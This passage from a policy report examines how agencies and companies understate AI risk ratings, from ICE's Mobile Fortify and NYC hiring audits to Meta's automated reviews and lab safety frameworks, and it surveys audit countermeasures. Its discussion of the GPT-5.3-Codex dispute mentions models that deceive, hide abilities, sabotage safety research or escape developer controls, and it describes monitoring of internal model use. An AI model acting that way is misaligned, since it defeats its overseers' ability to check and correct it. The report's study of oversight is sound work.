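| Answer Engine, an airport security screening tool | Raised to high-impact | None, but the department added safeguard information |

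The licence plate tool shows more signs of evasion than the Oak Ridge systems. ICE had been using it since September 2025 and had finished none of its safeguards. The memo exempts high-impact pilots from those safeguards, but only if the pilots are limited in scale and duration. ICE may have cut the tool back to a small trial, but it published nothing to show that it had. The department's changes didn't all go in one direction, though, since it upgraded Answer Engine.

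### Mobile Fortify: a high rating without finished safeguards

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE officers use to identify people they meet. An officer photographs a person's face or fingerprints, and the app sends the images to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems compare them with government records and return possible matches. In an email that the news site 404 Media obtained, ICE told officers to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

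ICE and CBP both rated the app high-impact. But a copy of ICE's January 2026 entry in the Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists the app as operational since 20 May 2025, with every safeguard still "in progress". These included the impact assessment, the independent review, the appeal process and the testing that should come before deployment. ICE had used the app in the field for eight months without identifying its potential impacts, which it planned to do in the impact assessment.

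ICE and CBP also divided the work. In its entry, ICE states that it did not train, test or evaluate the AI models, which belong to CBP, and refers readers to CBP's entry for details. CBP can test how accurately the models match faces, but ICE decides whom to photograph and what to do about a match. Someone therefore has to assess the whole process, including what happens to people the app misidentifies.

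The app also went through a separate privacy screen. Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* describes a joint "privacy threshold analysis", a required first step that determines whether a new system needs a full privacy impact assessment and a public notice. The analysis recorded that the app captures facial images and fingerprints. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project dates the analysis to February 2025, about three months before ICE began using the app. Completing this intake screen does not complete the full privacy assessment it can trigger.

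The memo required ICE to finish the safeguards by 3 April 2026 or stop using the app. FedScoop still described the app as deployed after that date, before the department had updated its inventory. The July update may have filled the gaps, but FedScoop's account of it doesn't cover Mobile Fortify. The public evidence therefore shows that ICE used the app for months without completing the safeguards, but not whether it completed them later. Better screening questions would not have helped, because the existing ones had already produced the right answer and someone still needed the authority and the will to switch the app off.

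### New York City: employers who decide the law doesn't apply

New York City has enforced a similar rule on private employers since July 2023. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

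The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. As with "principal basis", whether a tool is covered depends on how people use its output. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and they don't have to file anything if they conclude they aren't.

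For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that their tool fell outside the definition. An outsider can't tell which, so the researchers called the result "null compliance" rather than non-compliance.

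Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often, and a value below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The audited tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results could also have avoided publishing them by dropping the tool or deciding that the law didn't cover it. The worst tools would then be missing from the public record.

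The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few rejected applicants would know that a tool had scored them, so the low number is weak evidence of compliance. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline didn't reach the right department. The department largely agreed with the audit's recommendations.

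The auditors' 17 cases were potential violations, and some of the employers might have had a valid reason to consider themselves exempt. But the difference between one and 17 suggests that, as with device recalls, the number of problems found depends on who checks. A simple fix would be to require every employer that uses a hiring tool, including those that believe they are exempt, to file a short statement. The EU's registration duty for self-exempted systems works this way.

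### Why published records make reclassification visible

Outsiders noticed the changes at Oak Ridge and Homeland Security because agencies had published an earlier rating for the same system. Under OMB's rules, agencies post their inventories as data files, keep a discontinued use listed as retired for another year, and may not withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment. Anyone who has kept the old file can compare it with the new one.

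Readers can spot a lowered rating only if they can match a system's old and new entries. Each use has an identification number, but agencies may remove the numbers from the public version. Brookings had to match uses by agency and name, so its count would probably have missed a system that got both a new name and a lower rating. Agencies can also delete entries. Homeland Security deleted one for AskTSA, an assistant for staff who answer travellers' questions, without giving a reason.

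*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries in Canada's register of federal AI systems, which the government first published in November 2025. The fields the paper describes include a system's purpose, users, developer and data sources, but not its impact level under the country's scored questionnaire. If a department moved a system to a lower level, the register entry could stay the same.

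They found other omissions:

- About a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses.
- Entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the output or recognise errors.
- Many entries make no mention of uncertainty, even for systems that classify or summarise and are bound to make some mistakes.
- Few entries refer to a completed impact assessment. An earlier study that Das and colleagues cite found published assessments for only 4% of 303 automated government tools, although not all of those tools necessarily needed one.

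The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which flags travellers and goods as high-risk, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. That information would determine whether the tool was high-impact under the American test.

Some systems may be missing from the register. It covers 42 of the Canadian government's more than 200 organisations, though many of the others may not use AI. It has no entry named Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications. The department may have listed it under another name or may not consider it AI. Das and colleagues studied the register rather than the systems, so they can't tell which.

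Comparing an agency's yearly records, even complete ones, shows only what changed. If an agency rated a system low from the start, no earlier entry contradicts that rating. Agencies that publish detailed entries also expose themselves to more criticism than those that publish little. Health and Human Services listed two high-impact uses among its 447. That count may be accurate, but confirming it would require examining a sample of the other 445, because comparing one year's file with the next can't show whether they were rated correctly.

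## What company documents, disclosures and surveys show

Companies don't have to publish lists of the AI systems they have screened, so their ratings can't be compared from year to year as those of US agencies can. Outsiders have to rely on leaked documents, company reports, staff surveys and public arguments over particular releases. Meta is the best-documented case, because leaked documents and the company's statements describe the same questionnaire.

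### Meta's instant decisions

Until 2025, people did almost all of Meta's reviews of new features for problems such as privacy violations, harm to children and the spread of false content. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* revealed internal plans to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. Before launch, the team must verify that it has met those requirements. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could reach users. Now the product team decides whether a person reviews the project, which happens only in some cases, such as when the project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback.

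The team therefore influences the result when it answers the questions, when it decides whether to ask for a human reviewer, and when it confirms that it has met the requirements. An understated answer to the questions can shorten the list of requirements that the team later has to confirm.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to make privacy a priority. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". His account is useful evidence about incentives because he knew the company, but he had left three years earlier and did not describe a particular false answer. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable.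 She thought a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, with people checking it.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. The internal documents showed that the company was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both could be true, since even a sensitive area has many minor updates. But the questionnaire helps determine which projects count as low-risk, so Meta's assurance depends on accurate answers.

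Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the report in an interview with IAPP, saying "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". By his account, people write rules in advance and software applies them, for example to make sure a new product deletes data correctly. A case goes to a person if the software flags an issue or the rules don't cover the case.

If the system works as Sherman described, it applies fixed rules, so a team can't persuade it with reassuring prose as it might persuade a language model. But teams can learn fixed rules more easily from experience, and the rules still depend on facts the team supplies. Sherman's account addresses the fear that a machine is making the judgments, but it doesn't establish whether the information the system receives is reliable.

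Audits could catch false answers, but they need staff. Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* that Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025 because technology could now handle routine work. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the number at more than 100 people.

The cuts alone don't show that Meta has too few auditors. If a company automated 18,000 assessments a year and audited 5% of them, with each audit taking two working days, the 900 audits would occupy about eight full-time employees. Meta could afford that many, but neither its reply to NPR nor Sherman's account included the number of audits or the proportion that found a wrong decision.

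### When software fills in the form

Meta has since automated part of the answering as well. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* in March 2026 that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that its experts often used to spend hours gathering information and completing intake forms. AI now prefills important documents and scans product proposals for problems during development. It usually does the first review, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases.

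Prefilling could make each of the six forms of gaming harder or easier:

| Form of gaming | Why it might become harder | Why it might become easier |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | The team has to overwrite a true answer taken from its own records | The team can leave a favourable mistake in place |
| Slanted wording | The software describes similar projects in similar words | The team can slant the proposal that the software reads |
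| Cosmetic redesign | A scan of the code may show how little has changed | The team can quickly compare the forms that different designs produce |
| Splitting | The software can connect proposals from different teams | Filing several forms takes little more work than filing one |
| Relabelling | The software can compare the label "pilot" with the number of users | The label carries over from the proposal to the form |
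| Never submitting | A scan may find a project that has no form | Projects kept outside the scanned systems remain invisible |

Which effect is larger depends on which records the software can read. If it reads only the team's proposal, it mostly repeats what the team chose to say, but the team has less control over the result if the software also reads code, data permissions and launch plans.

Teams may also correct errors in prefilled forms more often when the errors overstate risk than when they understate it. Suppose software fills in 1,000 forms, understating the risk on 50 and overstating it on another 50. Teams notice and correct 45 of the overstatements, because these would bring extra work, but only ten of the understatements. The finished forms then contain 40 understatements and five overstatements, although no employee has typed a false answer. Employees who noticed an understatement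 and kept quiet were being deceitful, while those who never looked closely made an honest mistake that their incentives encouraged.

Meta's use of experts to check the AI's work matters because software can also approve invented details. In the NeurIPS experiment, the AI checker approved details that appeared nowhere in the papers. If similar models fill in a form and then review it, they may miss the same problems. Protti describes improvements, including earlier warnings and more consistent safeguards, but doesn't publish an error rate.

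### What Microsoft's referral numbers leave out

Microsoft publishes both its criteria for closer review and the number of cases it receives. Under the policy in Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI about sensitive uses. A system qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to healthcare;
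- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might;
- restrict human rights, as camera systems in public spaces could restrict the right to assemble.

Including foreseeable misuse makes it harder for a team to avoid review by stating a narrow purpose. A team can't ignore the risk that customers will use a staff scheduling tool to choose whom to fire just because the brochure doesn't mention that use. But words such as "consequential" and "significant" still leave room for judgement.

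The caseload has grown quickly. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) reports more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024, and the figure for the year to June 2026 was nearly 2,500. Microsoft handled more than 450 sensitive cases in that later year, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has handled since 2019. Teams may have become more willing to refer their work, or the company may have built more AI.

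To calculate the referral rate, an outsider would need the total number of systems that teams screened. Dividing 450 by 2,500 gives 18%, but this isn't the referral rate because the sensitive-uses programme covers every type of AI, and 23% of its cases in 2024 did not involve generative models.

Some teams refer their systems even when money is at stake. Nearly 30% of the sensitive cases in the latest year, or roughly 130, were custom systems for particular customers, and a team with a customer waiting has a strong reason to avoid delay. The figures don't show how many other teams failed to refer theirs.

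One case illustrates how both a product team and patients might benefit from referral. Smart Impression, a feature for radiologists, drafts the summary of a scan report from the doctor's findings. Its review identified the risk that a draft might not match those findings. The product team kept the feature off by default and required a radiologist to approve each draft before it entered a patient's record. More than 100 radiologists then tried the feature on 40,000 reports before its wider release.

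By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged. That could mean the drafts were good, some doctors approved them too readily, or both. If the team had called the product a typing aid and gone through a lighter safety review, it might have launched without these safeguards, even though a doctor would still have been officially in charge.

### Staff who never submit their AI

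Company caseloads omit tools that employees never report. The University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive company information into public tools. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own work.

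KPMG sells advice about AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, although university researchers led the study. The answers are self-reported, so some people may have hidden their rule-breaking from the survey too, and others may not have known their employer's policy.

The survey covers more than failures to submit a system for review. An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot may break a privacy rule without deploying anything that needs full safety review, whereas a manager who uses the same chatbot to rank job applicants has created an unreviewed hiring tool. The survey makes it likely that many organisations have some unreported uses, but it can't show how many of those are high-risk.

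An organisation could ask its staff whether their team has put an AI system into use without filing the form. To protect people who answer honestly, it could have each respondent secretly toss a coin, answer "yes" on heads, and tell the truth on tails, so that nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin. If 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who told the truth, which implies that about 20% of all respondents are on teams with an unreported system. The estimate is less precise than one from direct questions, so the method needs a large sample, and respondents have to trust it enough to follow the instructions.

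### When a new model needs fresh tests

At a frontier laboratory, the screen is often a rule about which models or changes need new tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. The cybersecurity thresholds bring these duties:

| Rating | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
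|---|---|---|
| High | Remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target | Protect the model from theft, add safeguards against misuse before external release, and add safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard |

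OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Top management can accept or reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The people who rate the model may come from outside the team that built it, but they all work for the company that wants to release it.

The framework covers new frontier models. It covers minor updates and distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs) only when their capabilities have risen unexpectedly. This is circular, because a company may not notice an unexpected rise until it runs the tests. Quick tests on every version can reduce the problem if they measure the relevant skills.

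Other laboratories have used growth in computation to decide when to test models again. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Effective compute is the amount of training computation, adjusted for improvements in technique. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

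Anthropic's rule compared each new model with the last one the company had fully assessed, which prevents a company from avoiding assessment through a series of small steps. Suppose a company fully assesses a model and then releases three more, each with three times the effective compute of the one before. If each release is compared only with its immediate predecessor, none reaches a fourfold trigger for assessment. Compared with the last fully assessed model, the second release has nine times the effective compute and needs an assessment. But outsiders can't easily check effective compute, because it includes an adjustment based on the company's estimate of its own improvements.

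Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, called for risk reports every three to six months. A fixed schedule is harder to avoid than a test of whether a model is new enough to need a review, because it applies whatever the company calls its latest release. Google DeepMind's later versions use early-warning tests with alert thresholds, which should give the company time to respond before a model reaches a dangerous capability.

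The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lets a company that signs it do less evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks the company has already found acceptable. The new model must not score meaningfully higher than the reference model on quick benchmark tests. The company must also foresee no materially different dangers and know of no change in the model or its safeguards that would increase the risk.

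This saves work on models that add little, such as a cheaper version of an existing one. But what a company foresees and knows depends partly on how hard it has looked, so, as with Canada's rule for unknown answers, a team that suspects a problem may benefit from completing the comparison before it investigates. The benchmark condition limits this somewhat because the company has to run some tests, but a model could match its predecessor on all of them and still have a new skill they don't measure.

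### Thresholds based on training compute

Some laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models face stricter duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶, counting later fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets both sets of rules, covers models that those laws define as frontier or systemic-risk. The company's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on a legal compute threshold.

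A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Three invented models show how the EU threshold would apply:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
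| Medium | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Small, distilled | 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | No |

A company could shorten the medium model's training slightly to stay safely below the compute threshold, or distil the large model into the small one. Yew and colleagues list the threshold among the lawful ways around the Act, and cite earlier research that calls the threshold a "gameable proxy measure".

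The Act also counts the computation used to make synthetic training data. If the large model wrote one trillion tokens for the small one, that would add roughly 8 × 10²³ operations, bringing the small model's total to 2.6 × 10²⁴. This is still about a quarter of the threshold, unless regulators also count the computation used to train the large model. Even below the threshold, the small model might acquire some of the large one's dangerous skills.

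A model just below the compute threshold is weak evidence of gaming, because companies also build smaller models to cut running costs and respond faster. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a company can argue that its model above the threshold does not pose one. Compute is easier to check than a judgement of risk, because an inspector can compare a company's figure with its hardware records and cloud bills.

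### Two releases without the usual report

Some disputes about labels concern the system card or model card, the safety report that companies usually publish with a new model. A company that doesn't publish one may still have run its safety tests, but outsiders can't check what it tested.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card. The company told the news site TechCrunch that the model wouldn't get one because it was "not a frontier model". When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, it published some safety results. Its head of safety systems argued that the model introduced no new ways to interact with it and did not surpass the capabilities of o3, another OpenAI model.

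The argument for a lighter report on GPT-4.1 was reasonable, because a model that is weaker in every relevant way than one already tested adds little risk. But OpenAI released o3 and its system card two days after GPT-4.1, so outsiders could not compare the two models at first. They also could not check whether GPT-4.1 counted as "frontier", because the term had no public cutoff.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published no model card for several weeks. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company used experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, gather feedback and improve it before a full launch. But Google soon let ordinary users of its Gemini app try the model for free, so the label, which described the model's stage of development, was a poor guide to how many people could use it.

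Google published a model card in April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a promise of openness made at an international summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. If so, the label delayed publication, not the safety testing.

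### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A third dispute concerns whether OpenAI skipped safeguards against misalignment when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. These safeguards deal with the danger that the model itself will deceive people, hide its abilities or sabotage safety research. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes separate safeguards against misuse, including monitors that divert suspicious requests to a less capable model.

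The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without these additional safeguards. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a commitment in the framework could lead to a fine. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports both the allegation and OpenAI's response that it was confident it had complied. OpenAI argued that the safeguards are necessary only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work for extended periods without human direction, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown.

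The disagreement turns on three passages in the Preparedness Framework:

| Passage | Content | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for High cybersecurity | Requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use and doesn't mention autonomy | The Midas Project |
| Explanation of the cybersecurity risk | Describes the danger of a model escaping OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI |
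| Entry on long-range autonomy | Calls for a misalignment report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Unclear, because it may apply only once a model has shown such autonomy |

The duty has no exception for models without autonomy, which favours the Midas Project. But the reason for the duty involves autonomy, so OpenAI's reading isn't far-fetched. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and explained its interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before relying on it.

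The facts are also disputed. Nolan reports that OpenAI has no definitive way to measure autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the opinion of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Since the duty concerns large-scale internal use, an investigator would also need to know how widely OpenAI's staff used the model. In February 2026, the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

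In May 2026, OpenAI replaced the Preparedness Framework with the new Frontier Governance Framework as its designated framework under the California law. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond legal requirements. If only the newer document counts as the legal framework, breaking a promise that appears only in the older one might no longer violate the company's legal duty to follow its framework. The change doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to weaken its commitments, because a company operating under both Californian and European rules has an ordinary reason to write one document for regulators.

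### A costly rating that OpenAI gave itself

Later in 2026, OpenAI gave one of its own models a rating with burdensome consequences. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. After more tests, it confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI treated uncertainty differently for GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex and concluded from indirect evidence that the model lacked it. With Astra, it applied stricter safeguards before it was sure the model had reached the threshold. The evidence also differed, since tests of Astra had shown large advances in cybersecurity, while OpenAI said its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. Still, a rule that set the burden of proof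 in advance would give a company less room to choose the one that suits it.

The Astra decision also gives some idea of how much a rating can delay a company's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning training on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, as did many other uses of Astra. Some of these delays resulted from a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rather than from the rating.

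A team that expected such delays would have a strong reason to argue for a lower rating. OpenAI chose the higher one anyway, which suggests that companies don't always rate their models as low as they can. Honesty, fear of a serious accident and outside scrutiny could all explain the choice. So could marketing, since announcing a dangerous capability can advertise how powerful a model is.

According to the same statement, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of internal activities on those it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every training run or other use in which models had access to tools.

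OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as one called Sol. It monitors every use of Astra that involves tools. Such a rule leaves teams less freedom than asking which activities are riskiest, because they can't exempt a run by calling it routine. But someone still has to decide how capable a new model is before the rule can apply. The monitoring also takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, so teams short of computing power have a reason to argue that their model is less capable than Sol.

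OpenAI said in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from research to external release. A check only before public release comes too late for risks that arise while a company is training a model or using it internally.

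### Intent and the screens that outsiders can't see

None of these cases proves that anyone tried to game a screen. "Experimental" and "not a frontier model" could be convenient labels, sincere descriptions or both. To establish intent, an investigator would need evidence of what the people who chose the label believed, such as earlier drafts or messages between colleagues. Boeing's pilots left such messages, but the only person prosecuted was acquitted.

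Outsiders also can't see most internal screens. Meta hasn't published its full questionnaire or the results of its audits, and Microsoft's reports don't include its routing questions or list the systems that received lighter review because of them. Outsiders usually learn about a laboratory's model only when the laboratory releases or announces it, so they may never get to dispute the rating of a variant that only staff use.

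The cases that become public are not a representative sample. Employees are more likely to leak documents about a change that worries them, while companies prefer to publish examples in which their reviews worked. Smart Impression may be typical of Microsoft's sensitive cases or one of the best. It is also unclear whether the box-checking Krieger remembers at Meta was typical, because neither company has published a random sample of its completed forms.

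## Which countermeasures have been tested and how they would work for AI

Most field experiments on honest reporting come from pollution control and tax collection, not AI. They provide good support for independent checking and third-party records. Random verification audits reliably measure missed cases, but the evidence that they change behaviour is mixed. Moving the signature line on a form, once a popular idea, doesn't work. Most other designs that organisations use or propose are supported by argument rather than experiments.

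### Checkers who don't depend on the people they check

The Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. But the factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported bad results could lose the client. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

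Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They left about half of 473 plants under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
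- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more (52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter).

The researchers also sent the engineers to some plants under the old system to measure how inaccurate the auditors' reports were. The auditors reported that 93% of those plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found that 59% were above it.

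| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the change can't be explained by better auditors.

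Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread of readings). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where a plant exceeded it tenfold. So honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

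The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits, very tentatively, at $7,300. They also warn that over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors.

A company could copy the Gujarat reforms by drawing reviewers at random from outside the product division, paying them from a central budget, and having a second reviewer repeat some of their work. Under Canada's rule, a department picks its own peer reviewer and may pay the fee, which is closer to the old Gujarat system.

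AI reviews have nothing like a pollution meter, however, and two honest reviewers can disagree about a risk. If reviewers earned more for agreeing with a colleague, they might give the conventional rating instead of the one they believed. Rechecks would work better on facts, such as which data a system reads, than on risk ratings. Assigning reviewers at random also requires a pool of qualified people, which a small firm may not have.

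### Records that someone else keeps

Employers, banks and other third parties report much of people's income to Denmark's tax authority, and taxpayers report the rest themselves. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which tax officials took a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

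The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that people reported themselves. Earlier audits and threatening letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties. People who earn self-reported income may differ from ordinary employees, so the first comparison alone doesn't prove that third-party reporting kept people honest. The letters are stronger evidence because their recipients were chosen at random.

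Organisations already hold similar records about their AI systems:

| Answer on the form | Record to compare it with | How a team could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a pilot with 50 users" | Access logs, which show how many accounts use the system | Several people share an account |
| "It uses no personal data" | Data permissions, which list the databases it can open | Staff paste the data in by hand |
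| "We have no AI to declare" | Procurement files, which list purchased software | A supplier adds AI to a product the team already has |
| "This is a minor update" | The code repository, which stores every earlier version | The supplier hosts the model, so changes to it don't appear |

A mismatch is a reason to ask a question, but it does not prove that an answer was false. For example, a tool may have permission to open a database it never uses.

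The records used to check the questionnaire should be kept by someone with no stake in the launch. Workers find it hard to hide their wages from the tax office when their employer reports them. If a product team can edit its own logs, it can make them match its answers, so the security department could export the access logs and the finance department the purchasing files. Staff may reasonably object to some of this, since logs that show who uses a system also show how individuals work.

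These records can also reveal systems that have no form. A company could have its infrastructure staff issue credentials for live use only to systems with a completed form. A team could still use an outside chatbot on a personal account, but it could no longer release a product to customers unnoticed.

The Danish results also support the advice from the audit models to spend scarce audit time on claims that no other record confirms.

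### Random verification audits

In the earlier example of 1,000 submissions, 60 teams with high-risk systems shaded their answers, and the light route received 880 systems, including 70 missed cases. The organisation doesn't know about these 70, but if it gives a full review to a random 5% of the light route, it has a good chance of learning that something is wrong.

| | All answers honest | 60 high-risk teams shade their answers |
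|---|---|---|
| Systems on the light route | 820 | 880 |
| Missed cases among them | 10 | 70 |
| Systems checked (5%) | 41 | 44 |
| Missed cases the checks should find, on average | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Chance of finding at least one | 40% | 98% |

The organisation can then estimate the total:

missed cases ≈ systems on the light route × missed cases found ÷ systems checked.

If the 44 checks find four missed cases, the estimate for all 880 systems on the light route is 880 × 4 ÷ 44 = 80, or about 9%. The 95% range is wide, from about 20 missed cases to about 190. Checking 176 systems (20%) and finding 14 missed cases would give an estimate of 70 and narrow the range to roughly 40 to 110. Finding none in 44 checks would be only mildly reassuring, because that would happen about one time in 20 even if the light route had 55 missed cases.

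The extra work is manageable in this example. The shaded answers cut the number of full reviews from 180 to 120. Adding 44 audits brings the total to 164, still below the 180 reviews needed if everyone had answered honestly.

The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every high-risk system they check. If they miss half, they will find fewer than two on average, and the estimate will be half what it should be. An organisation can measure how many they miss by adding, without telling them, some systems whose risks it has already established. It also has to ask why each high-risk system they find was exempted, because the count includes honest mistakes as well as gaming.

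Random checks may change behaviour less than checks the regulator targets. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for some Indian plants and required the additional inspections to be random. Compliance rose only slightly, which the researchers attribute to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the researchers' simulations, the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though its information about the plants was poor.

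Random rechecks did succeed in the auditor experiment, but they tested auditors, who could lose pay or future work if they were wrong. The random inspections often reached plants that the regulator would hardly have punished. Auditing 5% of AI forms would similarly deter few teams unless the penalty was very large, as the inequality in the section on theory implies.

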